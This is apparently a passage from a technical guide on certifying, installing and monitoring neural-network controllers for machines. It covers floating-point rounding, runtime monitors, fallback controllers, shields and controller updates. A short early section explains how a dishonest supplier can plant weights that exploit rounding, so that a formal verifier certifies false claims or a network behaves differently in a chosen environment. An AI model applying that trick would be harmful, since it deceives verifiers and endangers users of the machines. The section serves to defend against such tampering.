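The proofs described earlier assume exact arithmetic, but most processors use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision (32 bits) but 1 in double precision (64 bits). Doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both. The result therefore depends on the number format and the order of operations, and a compiler may change that order.

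The effect can be large enough to matter for the example machine. Suppose training had produced this network with one neuron:

u = −ReLU(x + 4,000,000) + 4,000,000.

In exact arithmetic, u equals −x for every x between −1 and 1, so all the earlier proofs apply. But single-precision numbers near four million are 0.25 apart. The program rounds x + 4,000,000 to the nearest of them, and subtracting four million afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits, so the machine gets its commands in steps of 0.25.

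Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest supplier could. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, built the same trick into image classifiers. A formally verified tool had certified that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer. Murray then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, a search found a change within the certified limit that altered the answer. On two other networks, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

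On the unmodified networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual size of change, only for changes of about two millionths or less. This suggests that single-precision rounding disturbs an honestly trained network very little, although Murray tested classifiers, not controllers in a closed loop.

The danger is greater if someone wants to deceive the verifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that two verifiers could certify false claims because of rounding. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and behave differently in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A manufacturer that buys its weights should therefore not rely only on a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic.

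### A rounded command that keeps the limit but never settles

Steps of 0.25 can also result from a deliberate choice of a coarse number format. Suppose the program rounds each command of the example machine to the nearest multiple of 0.25, from −1 to 1. The rounding changes the command by at most 0.125, so from any deviation within the safety limit

|x'| ≤ 0.5 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.125 = 0.5875.

The machine stays within the limit, and the safety proof survives.

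The proof that the machine settles no longer holds once the commands are rounded. When the deviation is smaller than 0.125, the rounded command is zero and the deviation grows by 20% a step. Starting from 0.9, the deviation goes to 0.38, 0.11, 0.13, −0.02 and −0.03. After five steps the machine seems to have settled within 0.05 of the set point, and a test that checked only the fifth step would pass it, but by the ninth step it is outside that range again. The deviation continues to shrink and grow indefinitely, staying within 0.15 of the set point, unless it happens to be exactly zero.

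### Carrying the largest difference into the proof

Engineers can handle all such errors together if they know d, the largest possible difference between the installed program's command and the verified one. The closed loop is then

x' = 0.5x + 0.7e, with |e| ≤ d.

The three requirements for the example machine tolerate very different values of d:

| Requirement | Largest permitted d |
|---|---|
| Never exceed a deviation of 1 | 0.71 |
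| Settle within 0.05 in five steps | 0.0138 |
| Return within 0.05 five steps after a push of 0.6 | 0.0080 |

Rounding to steps of 0.25 gives a d of 0.125, which meets only the first requirement. Steps of 1/64 give a d of 0.0078, which meets all three, and the resulting 129 commands fit in eight bits. But the limits on d must also cover other errors. Sensor errors of up to 0.01 affect this loop in the same way and can by themselves exceed the limit in the last row, so the engineers would need a better sensor or a recovery time of six steps.

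Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, turn this idea into a complete method. In one of their examples, a robot can only move towards a wall. A rule that always picks a speed low enough to avoid reaching the wall before the next decision is safe in real arithmetic. But when the robot is almost touching the wall, even a tiny error in the speed causes a collision, and braking earlier only postpones the problem. If the robot can also reverse, there is a rule that is safe despite small errors. They proved one particular controller safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both speed and measured position.

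That proven margin lets engineers use less precise arithmetic. A tool called Daisy generates fixed-point code, which stores numbers as integers with an agreed position for the binary point, and calculates a certified bound on the rounding error. At 32 bits, the robot's program had an error of about five millionths and took 68 clock cycles. Daisy used the margin to produce a version with at most 17 bits, which took 30 cycles.

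Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to a cruise controller with 256 neurons and more than 12,000 parameters. The existing safety rule failed their check because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. They revised the rule and proved the network safe for unlimited time. Checking the network took about two minutes without allowing for errors and 9.3 minutes when allowing for them. Generating the code took another hour and a half. For two aircraft collision avoidance networks, the proof took up to 27 minutes and generating the code took less than two hours.

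### Verifying the floating-point code itself

Another option is to verify the program's source code with tools that model actual computer arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, their verdicts are too unreliable to be the main evidence for a release.

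The benchmark also shows why the code needs checking. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. In single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at the next tested value above 15, so a proof that assumes it never falls would not hold for the program. Tools can also report violations that do not occur in the program. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 claims that other tools had disproved into C, they could not reproduce the counterexamples for two.

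Murray's method keeps the bound for exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound, much like d above, on how far rounding can move the outputs. This avoids analysing the code line by line and takes milliseconds per input. He proved the theory in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, but the certifier he ran is a separate, unverified program.

### Integer and circuit controllers

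The order of integer additions doesn't affect the result as long as no sum overflows its storage. Two correct implementations of an integer network therefore give identical commands, and engineers can verify the exact function that the machine computes.

Kresse and Lampert trained integer policies for five simulated robots. Weights and internal values needed only two or three bits, while the measurements needed three to eight. The program in their later paper, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025), uses no multiplications. It compares each measurement with 63 thresholds and passes the yes-or-no answers through two layers of small lookup tables, usually 1,024 per layer. It then counts the ones in the second layer's output and looks up the command. Each table has six input bits, so 64 stored bits describe it completely.

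The next table gives the median total reward (in thousands) of ten trained policies for each robot, and the time to compute a command on the same type of small FPGA.

| Simulated robot | Full precision | Integer network | Lookup circuit | Integer time | Circuit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 µs | 0.02 µs |
| HalfCheetah | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 243 µs | 0.03 µs |
| Hopper | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 µs | 0.03 µs |
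| Humanoid | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 15 µs | 0.02 µs |
| Walker2d | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 162 µs | 0.03 µs |

The circuits did about as well as full-precision networks except on HalfCheetah, where their reward was a third lower. Kresse and Lampert accepted an integer network if its average reward was within one standard deviation of the full-precision network's. This criterion is loose, as the Hopper result suggests, and it isn't a safety requirement.

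Exact arithmetic doesn't necessarily make verification easy. Checking quantised networks in general is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than checking ReLU networks in real arithmetic, an NP-complete problem. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) leaves open whether an upper bound on the difficulty for fixed-point arithmetic also holds for floating-point formats in general.

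Lookup circuits are easier to check in a closed loop because they divide the states into boxes with one constant command each. The example machine with rounded commands works the same way, with nine intervals between −1 and 1. For deviations from 0.625 to 0.875, for instance, the command is −0.75 and the next deviation lies between 0.225 and 0.525. Checking all nine intervals shows that 0.525 is the true maximum, slightly below the general bound of 0.5875.

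*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses these boxes to repair circuits that fail verification. Its program, ReachECO, starts at the step where verification fails and searches for a different command that avoids the danger. If that step is too late for a change to help, it goes back one step and tries again. Once it finds a safe command, it changes only the affected boxes. It repaired five cruise controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for unlimited time. In a docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 boxes, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

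A car controller in the same paper had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO made the controller provable in 42 seconds by changing 39 boxes. The experiment doesn't show whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verifier's model of the car was too conservative. All three tasks had few state variables.

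### When the command arrives late

The time limit for delivering a command depends on the machine. Kresse and Lampert cite limits of about 100 milliseconds for automated driving, a few milliseconds for the inner control loop of a robot arm or quadcopter, and 100 microseconds for a tokamak. Reading the sensors takes up part of that time, so the network has less time than these limits allow.

Suppose every command of the example machine takes effect one step late, which gives the loop from the section on testing:

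x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − 0.7x_{t−1}.

Engineers check whether the system is stable by looking for solutions of the form zᵗ. This gives z² = 1.2z − 0.7, whose roots are 0.6 ± 0.58i. Both roots have size √0.7, or about 0.84, which is less than 1, so oscillations die out. The stability result still holds, although the system takes more than five steps to settle.

This time the safety proof fails. If the machine starts at a deviation of 1 with no earlier command, nothing opposes the deviation's growth during the first step, and it reaches 1.2. No policy could prevent this, because its first command would come too late. The engineers can limit the starting deviation to 0.83, or have the program set a suitable command before it releases the machine.

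Occasional delays can also be dangerous. Suppose the machine is at rest and a push moves it to a deviation of 0.9. If the next command misses its deadline and the old command of zero stays in force, the deviation rises to 1.08. The longest time the program can take is therefore what matters, not the average.

Engineers can measure run times on the real hardware while all its other tasks are running, but the longest time they observe may not be the longest possible. If none of 10,000 independent measurements exceeds the deadline, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate, which at 100 steps a second is still about one miss every 33 seconds. For a guarantee, they have to calculate an upper limit from the program and the processor, or use hardware that takes a fixed number of cycles. The FPGA version of Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller takes 567 cycles, or less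 than six microseconds at 100 MHz.

### Comparing outputs and checking the program at start-up

These analyses don't help if someone exported the output weights in the wrong order. To catch such mistakes, engineers feed the same recorded measurements to the trained network and the installed program and compare the commands. The recordings should include the ends of the operating range and values close to any rounding threshold. If the controller has memory, engineers should also run both versions through long sequences, since small differences can build up.

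The permitted difference has to come from the requirements, and for the example machine it is at most 0.008. An engineer who set the limit at 0.15 because it seemed small enough would have accepted the version that never settles.

*TAO* (2025) concerns much larger networks than most controllers use. It calculates rounding bounds for each operation separately and adds tighter thresholds based on measurements on representative inputs. Undeclared quantisation typically causes differences far outside the bounds. Comparing the results of each operation also helps to locate an error, while comparing the final commands shows only that there is one.

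An untested measurement may produce a larger difference than any in a set of recordings, so the largest recorded difference is not a certified bound. Testing every input is possible only for very small controllers. Two eight-bit measurements have 65,536 combinations, but ten six-bit measurements have more than 10¹⁸. For larger controllers, the value of d in the proof has to come from an analysis of the arithmetic.

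After installation, the machine has to confirm at each start that it holds the approved program. It can hash the program, weights and settings and compare the result with the signed value in the release record. If they differ, the machine should not start the controller. The signed value must be the hash of the converted program, since the trained model's hash will never match.

A matching hash shows that the stored files are unchanged, but the processor may still execute them incorrectly. The machine can run a few stored test cases at start-up and compare the resulting commands with the expected ones. An integer controller's commands should match exactly. Neither check detects a bit that flips in working memory after start-up, so a machine that runs for months without a restart needs to repeat both checks during operation or use memory that detects and corrects errors.

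## Monitoring whether the release evidence still holds in operation

A matching hash at start-up confirms that the machine runs the approved program, but the machine itself may have changed since release. Suppose the example machine's actuator wears until its gain falls from 0.7 to 0.15. The closed loop becomes

x' = 1.2x − 0.15x = 1.05x.

A deviation of 0.5 now grows by 5% a step, even though the controller's weights have not changed. It reaches 0.99 after 14 steps and crosses the safety limit on the 15th, which takes 0.15 seconds at 100 steps a second.

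Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the conditions the evidence depends on still hold. They also have to work out what the machine should do after an alarm and whether it will still have time to do it.

### How the closed loop changes while the program does not

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in operation and those in training and testing. Wear is one cause. A heavier load that raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.75 also gives x' = 1.05x, even with a new actuator. The result is the same if a neighbouring machine starts reacting to the example machine and pushes it by 0.55 times the example machine's deviation. All three changes produce the same measurements and commands, so a monitor can detect that the response has changed but cannot identify the cause, which an engineer has to find.

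A replacement part can cause trouble by being too strong, because the example machine also becomes unstable at gains above 2.2.

Sensor drift is harder to notice. If the sensor gradually comes to read 0.1 too high, the policy drives the machine to a true deviation of −0.14, but the sensor shows −0.04, so the machine appears to have settled within 0.05 of the set point.

Other changes come from outside the machine. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a distillation column whose supply of waste heat varies and whose behaviour depends on rain and daily temperature swings. Operators who notice that a controller corrects every disturbance may also start loading parts less carefully, making the disturbances larger than those covered by the release evidence.

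### Range checks on inputs

The simplest monitor compares each measurement with the operating range. It can detect a disconnected sensor, an overheated machine or a target that nobody tested, and it is simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

The range check detects the worn actuator too late to be of much use. Every measurement stays between −1 and 1 until the 15th step, and by then the machine has already crossed the limit. Narrowing the permitted range to ±0.6 would raise the alarm at the fourth step, but it would also cause false alarms, because a healthy machine's measurements briefly exceed 0.6 after the largest push that its recovery requirement allows.

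### Comparing the predicted and measured response

A second kind of monitor uses the model of the plant to predict the next measurement. If the example machine measures a deviation of 0.5 and sends a command of −0.5, the model predicts that the next measurement will be 0.25. The worn machine instead measures about 0.525, a difference of about 0.275. Sensor errors of up to 0.01 can explain a difference of at most 0.022, so this monitor can raise an alarm after one step.

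However, the difference shrinks as the deviation shrinks. At a deviation of 0.02, the worn actuator changes the next measurement by only 0.011, which could be sensor error. Severe wear can therefore go unnoticed in a machine that rests near its set point until it gets a large push. Engineers can avoid this by scheduling a test movement, for instance from a deviation of 0.5 every morning, and calculating the gain from it as they did before release. If the daily results show the gain falling by 0.05 a year, the owner can predict years in advance when it will approach 0.2, below which the deviation grows.

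Unpredictable pushes make a single comparison less informative. If ordinary pushes reach 0.3, a difference of 0.275 does not prove that the actuator is worn. The monitor then has to combine comparisons from many steps, because pushes come from both directions, while a worn actuator always leaves the machine further from its set point than predicted.

This monitor also misses the drifting sensor. The 0.1 offset shifts each measurement by only 0.02 from its predicted value, which is within the sensor's normal error. Detecting the drift requires a second sensor or a regular check against a known position.

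### Detecting unfamiliar inputs statistically

A robot with dozens of sensors has too many normal combinations of measurements to list, so statistical detectors learn them from runs without faults. One of the oldest methods, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a set of measurements lies from the average, given how much each one usually varies and which ones vary together. It can flag a joint angle and a motor current that are normal on their own but almost never occur together.

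Other detectors learn to predict measurements. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for walking robots that runs alongside a finished policy 50 times a second. A network learns from simulated runs which value to expect for each measurement and how much that value normally varies. The monitor raises an alarm if one measurement is extremely unlikely or if many are somewhat unlikely. Checking each measurement separately helps detect a single faulty joint, which would hardly change an average over the whole robot.

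Munn and colleagues set the alarm thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot, so that constant differences between the simulator and the robot would not trigger alarms. Calibration should use a machine known to be in good condition, because the monitor will treat any existing actuator wear as normal. For the same reason, a monitor that keeps updating its thresholds in service may adapt to slow wear and raise no alarm before the actuator fails.

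An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) distinguishes planned movements that contradict a model of the plant from those that only differ from recorded behaviour, and warns that a single combined score does not show which has occurred.

### Tracking the safety margin

A monitor can also track the quantity that the requirement is about. For the example machine, the barrier function h(x) = 1 − x² from the section on proofs is a safety margin. If a new machine starts at a deviation of 0.5 and is not pushed, the margin rises from 0.75 to 0.94 in one step. On the worn machine, the margin falls to 0.72 and then to 0.70, which gives a warning while the machine is still well inside its limit.

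*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor of this kind in a simulated warehouse. The monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against constraints derived from standards for collaborative robots. In the same report's space-debris case, runtime monitors detected faults that engineers had injected.

Margin monitors don't respond to changes that have no effect on safety, so they avoid many unnecessary alarms. They still depend on correct measurements. With the drifting sensor, the monitor calculates a margin of 0.998 when the true margin is 0.98.

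### What a low false-alarm rate means at 100 steps a second

At 100 steps a second, a machine takes 360,000 steps an hour, so a monitor with one false alarm in 10,000 steps raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the actuator fails once a year, operators will receive about 315,000 false alarms for every real one, and they will probably have stopped responding long before it comes. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires a rate of about one in 260 million steps.

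The monitor could wait for three suspicious steps in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 300 years. But false alarms are rarely independent, because a vibration lasting a twentieth of a second affects five successive steps.

A more careful method accumulates evidence over time. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a fixed policy with a running score called an e-process. The monitor checks whether a learned barrier function still behaves as the proof requires, and it limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in an episode, however long it lasts.

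A simple e-process for the example machine is a score that starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 1.5 after a step that ends further out than predicted and by 0.5 after any other step. If pushes from either side are equally likely, a new machine ends a step further out than predicted at most half of the time. Its score therefore doesn't grow on average, and a theorem limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. On the worn machine, with only small pushes, almost every step ends further out than predicted, so the score passes 20 after eight steps. By then, a deviation that started at 0.5 has grown to 0.74.

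One false alarm in 20 episodes may still be too many. A factory with 100 machines, each running one episode a day, could get five false alarms a day. Reducing the probability to one in 10,000 means waiting for a score of 10,000, which takes 23 steps, but the worn machine crosses its limit on step 15. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it doesn't limit how many faults the monitor misses.

### Detection and false-alarm rates in recent studies

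Munn and colleagues tested their monitor on a real humanoid robot in 78 runs. In 63 of these they deliberately caused a problem, such as a collision, an added load, a delay or a motor fault. The monitor detected 54 of the 63 problems on its own and 56 when combined with a range check. Three older detectors each detected between 16 and 18.

The monitor raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs, during a run of ten minutes. Even if all 15 had lasted that long, this would be one false alarm in two and a half hours, or about ten a day in continuous operation. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the 95% upper bound on the share of normal runs with a false alarm is 28%. Munn and colleagues could run thousands of robots at once in simulation, and there they set the thresholds so that only 0.5% of normal runs caused an alarm. With those thresholds, the monitor detected 67%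 to 75% of the problems, depending on the task.

The monitor also exposed settings that were wrong from the start, including a low-level controller in the wrist whose gains were too low.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten frozen policies for each. With its threshold low enough to flag 95% of the steps after a fault, the best detector also flagged 12.8% of the fault-free steps, or about 13 false alarms a second at 100 steps a second. An operator would need a much stricter threshold, and the detector would then miss more faults or find them later.

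Their study also shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. Many detectors' scores rise towards the end of a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing scores after a fault with scores before it counts that rise as detection. When Mittag and colleagues applied such a comparison to runs without any fault, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find one. They therefore compared each score with the score at the same moment of a fault-free run. In an earlier benchmark, this correction had reduced one detector's result from 0.90 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

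The main comparison covers sensor noise, missing measurements, a sudden shift in the measurements and a stuck actuator, so it doesn't show how well these detectors find wear. Mittag and colleagues considered gradual degradation but left it out because, at high severity, it made three of the simulations numerically unstable. They also applied the three measurement faults to recordings after the run had ended, so only the stuck actuator affected the policy's later measurements, as a fault in a closed loop does.

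Simple detectors did well in several of these studies. Mittag and colleagues expected comparing forward and backward predictions to help, but they recommended a version that only predicts forwards. In Or's tests on artificially altered recordings of a robot pushing an object, plain prediction error scored 0.982 and a combination of several signals scored 0.957, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics, an average over the run and a measure of similarity to the training data. Its reported results match or beat those of much heavier methods, with about a six-hundredth of the computation.

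Several monitors can still be better than one if they detect different problems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a fast check for inconsistent behaviour with a slower check of whether the robot is progressing on its task. In simulation and on real robots, the combination allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor.

### Switching to a fallback controller in time

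In the Simplex arrangement, the learned policy normally runs the machine. When a monitor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The fallback may work slowly or waste energy, as long as it keeps the machine within its safety limit or brings it to a safe stop.

Stopping is not always safe. A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so the responses Munn and colleagues prepared include a controlled fall. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land.

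The switch also has to come early enough for the fallback to succeed. Suppose the example machine's commands cannot exceed 1 in either direction. With a new actuator, the strongest command takes a deviation x to 1.2x − 0.7, which is smaller than x everywhere within the safety limit. The fallback can therefore take over at any point. With the worn actuator, the strongest command gives

x' = 1.2x − 0.15,

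which is smaller than x only below 0.75. Beyond that point, no controller can bring the machine back.

Starting from a deviation of 0.5, the worn machine reaches 0.739 after eight steps and 0.776 after nine. The simple e-process raises its alarm after eight steps, which is just in time if the switch to the fallback is immediate. But an outward push of 0.02 during the next step would take the deviation to 0.756, even with the fallback already in control.

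Engineers therefore have to count every delay between the fault and the first effective command of the fallback. They should switch while every state the machine could reach in that time is still recoverable. If the alarm and the handover together take three steps, the process has to start before the deviation reaches 0.75/1.05³, or about 0.65, and earlier if pushes are likely.

An engineer who had calculated the recoverable states for a new actuator would have concluded that the switch to the fallback could wait until the limit. The evidence for the fallback therefore depends on the persistence assumption too. Both controllers also use the same worn actuator, so neither can act if it fails completely. A separate brake would protect against this.

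### Shields that replace unsafe commands

A shield overrides individual commands and otherwise leaves the policy in control. Suppose the policy sends a command of 0 when the deviation is 0.9. The shield calculates that the next deviation would be 1.08 and replaces the command with the closest one that keeps the deviation within 1, which is about −0.114. This correction works only while the shield's model is right. With the worn actuator, the corrected command results in a deviation of 1.06, which exceeds the limit.

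Corsi, Kim and Fox point out two other drawbacks in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026). The shield needs computing time at every step, and the command it chooses may be safe but bad for the task. Their method certifies part of the policy's input space before release and uses the shield only for the rest.

They divide the policy into two networks. A large one summarises camera images and spoken or written instructions in a few bounded numbers. A small one, with two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the command from this summary and simple safety measurements, such as the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. Only the small network needs verification. Its safety rules must hold for every possible summary, even if the large network completely misinterprets an image.

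Before release, a verifier divides the small network's inputs into a certified region, where its commands satisfy the rules, and an uncertified one. During operation, commands for inputs in the certified region go straight to the robot. For inputs in the uncertified region, the shield checks each command and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The table shows results for three simulated tasks, one of them with two large networks. The middle columns give values without and with the shield.

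| Task | Inputs certified | Task success | Safety violations | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, purpose-built network | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf network | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

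With the off-the-shelf network, the shield replaced about one command in 90, yet the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The size of the certified region didn't predict how often the shield intervened, because the intervention rate also depends on where the robot goes. Monitoring that rate could therefore be useful, since a rise after release would suggest that the robot or its surroundings have changed.

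Corsi and colleagues also ran a real robot for 18 episodes with the shield and found no collisions. Without the shield, it collided in 27.8% of episodes. The success rate was 61.1% with and without the shield. With only 18 shielded episodes, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate with the shield is still 15%.

The certificate also gives only a statistical guarantee. In the simulated tasks, the target is for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. The certificate covers rules about single commands, such as never driving forwards when an obstacle is too close. Whether following these rules prevents every collision depends on how quickly the robot stops, which can change with wear. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the safety sensors must also stay calibrated.

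### Whether a verified monitor makes a proof of the policy unnecessary

For some requirements, a proof about the policy is unnecessary if the monitor, the switch and the fallback are all verified. On the new example machine, the fallback can recover from every deviation within the limit, and a monitor only has to check one measured number in time. The machine will then respect the limit with any policy, however bad. Proving this is far easier than analysing a network with thousands of inputs.

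The argument is much weaker when the monitor is a statistical detector. The detector that Munn and colleagues tested missed seven of 63 problems, so it would reduce unhandled failures by a factor of nine at best. A safety function usually needs a much larger reduction.

Evidence about the policy also matters because the policy determines how often the machine needs rescuing. Suppose the monitor and fallback fail in one rescue out of 1,000. If the machine needs rescuing once every 100 hours, there will be an average of one accident per 100,000 hours. If it needs rescuing every hour, there will be one per 1,000 hours.

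Corsi and colleagues similarly object that, with a shield alone, engineers cannot tell before release how much the policy will rely on it or how much its interventions will reduce performance. A certificate for most of the input space bounds both. Verifying the monitor and only testing the policy therefore makes sense for a simple safety limit with a fallback that works throughout the operating range. Engineers still need direct evidence about the policy for settling times, product quality and states from which no fallback can recover.

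### Long-running use at a chemical plant

Some of the longest industrial experience with a learned controller comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller, and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, operates it. Almost everything published about the controller comes from these two companies.

The controller adjusts two valves on a distillation column. The conventional controllers had failed to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators set the valves by hand. According to Yokogawa (2022), a reinforcement-learning program trained the controller's policy in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked the policy against past and live data, including its response to earlier problems. In the customer account *"A world's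 first" is now routine*, Yokogawa adds that operators at first entered the recommended valve settings themselves.

The policy controlled the valves for 840 hours from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It returned to service after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of stable operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. The policy is still in routine use.

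This is useful evidence about seasonal change, which short laboratory tests cannot provide, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Even a full year without a dangerous failure only bounds the failure rate at about one in 2,900 hours, and the companies publish no counts of alarms or interventions. The plant's existing interlocks also stayed active, so good results for the whole installation don't show how safe the policy would be without them.

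It is less clear that the controller was fixed than the companies' emphasis on stability suggests. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the "same AI control model" could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but its customer account describes "a new version" that started after the shutdown in 2022. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of Yokogawa and a subsidiary, says that the model resumed without retraining but also calls the algorithm "constantly learning".

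Most likely, each version stayed fixed while it ran and engineers occasionally replaced it. Plant staff say they are building a new model and can go back to the current one if the new one doesn't work, which would make little sense for a policy that changed continuously. But the companies don't state outright that the parameters were constant, so an assessor would have to ask.

The plant's fallback is to stop the learned controller and return to normal operation, which for these valves used to mean manual control by experienced staff. During the first 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it. A Yokogawa executive says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that operators no longer needed to do anything. But a developer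 of the algorithm says in the same magazine's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that staff must still monitor the plant from the control room. If operators rarely adjust the valves by hand, they may lose the skill the fallback depends on. Regular practice would help preserve it.

Yokogawa (2025) has since announced that several coordinated controllers remove acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Payne (2025) reports in *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* that the company trained them in a simulator and then introduced them in three phases. When several controllers run connected equipment, replacing one can change the plant that the others control.

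### A fixed program with a faulty sensor

Companies have little reason to publish their products' failures, so success stories cannot establish how often fixed controllers fail after release. Accident investigations are more informative, and one of the best-documented cases involves conventional software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

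Engineers wrote MCAS by hand, and it did not change in service. The program used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so it could not recognise the false reading. Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors' readings and does not activate if they disagree.

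## Updating the controller or letting it keep learning

Boeing corrected MCAS by writing a new version, and the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months. The manufacturer of a learned controller may face a similar wait when the controller no longer suits its machine. The manufacturer can retrain the policy and release a new version, change only the commands that cause trouble, or let the controller keep learning while it runs the machine.

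Suppose the example machine's actuator has worn until its gain is 0.4 instead of 0.7. The loop is now x' = 0.8x, so the deviation takes 14 steps instead of 5 to settle within 0.05. A stronger response, u = −1.75x, would restore the original behaviour:

x' = 1.2x − 0.4 · 1.75x = 0.5x.

### Why retraining can change behaviour everywhere

Most weights in a network affect the command for many different measurements. Suppose the worn machine's load always pushes it the same way, so that its recorded data contain only deviations near 0.8. Retraining has to strengthen the command there from −0.8 to −1.4. The training program could increase an output weight, but it could also add a constant to the output:

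u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.6.

At 0.8, both changes give the right command, and the next deviation is 0.4. But the constant applies at every deviation, so the loop becomes x' = 0.8x − 0.24. A deviation of −0.8 now goes to −0.88, −0.944, −0.995 and then −1.036, which is past the safety limit. The old version would have brought the machine back from −0.8.

Engineers can mix old examples into the new training data to limit such side effects, but this doesn't always work. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes retraining cruise controllers on failures found by a verifier, together with safe examples from the original controller. The new versions passed verification, but on average 97% of their commands had changed. The same retraining changed 48% of the commands of ordinary ReLU networks. Continuing reinforcement learning for another 200,000 steps instead changed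 41%, and none of the resulting controllers was completely safe in simulation.

An updated controller can score better on average and still fail in cases the old version passed. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated runs and the new one fails in 20. If the old version passed 12 of those 20, the update has removed 42 failures and introduced 12 new ones, which engineers call regressions. To find regressions, engineers need to run both versions from the same starting states with the same disturbances.

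### Comparing two versions formally

Differential verification calculates a certified bound on how much two networks' commands can differ anywhere in the operating range. ReluDiff, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020, does this for networks with the same structure but different weights.

Suppose a slight retraining changes the example network's output weights from 1 to 1.02 in size. If a verifier bounds each network separately with intervals, the old command lies between −1 and 1 and the new one between −1.02 and 1.02. The difference could then be as large as 2.02, which is useless. ReluDiff instead follows the difference through the network. If a neuron's output changes from z to z + δ and the weight that multiplies it changes from w to w + Δ, the product changes by

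(w + Δ)(z + δ) − wz = (w + Δ)δ + Δz.

Both terms are small if the retraining was slight, and a ReLU can't enlarge a difference. In the example, δ is 0 and Δ has magnitude 0.02, so the commands differ by at most 0.02.

Engineers can use this bound in the old proof the same way they use the difference between a trained network and its installed copy. With a new actuator, the safety proof allows differences of up to 0.71, so it carries over. The proof that the system settles in five steps allows only 0.0138, so engineers have to redo it, even though the new version settles slightly faster (x' = 0.486x). The version for the worn actuator, u = −1.75x, differs from the old one by up to 0.75, so the safety proof doesn't carry over to it either.

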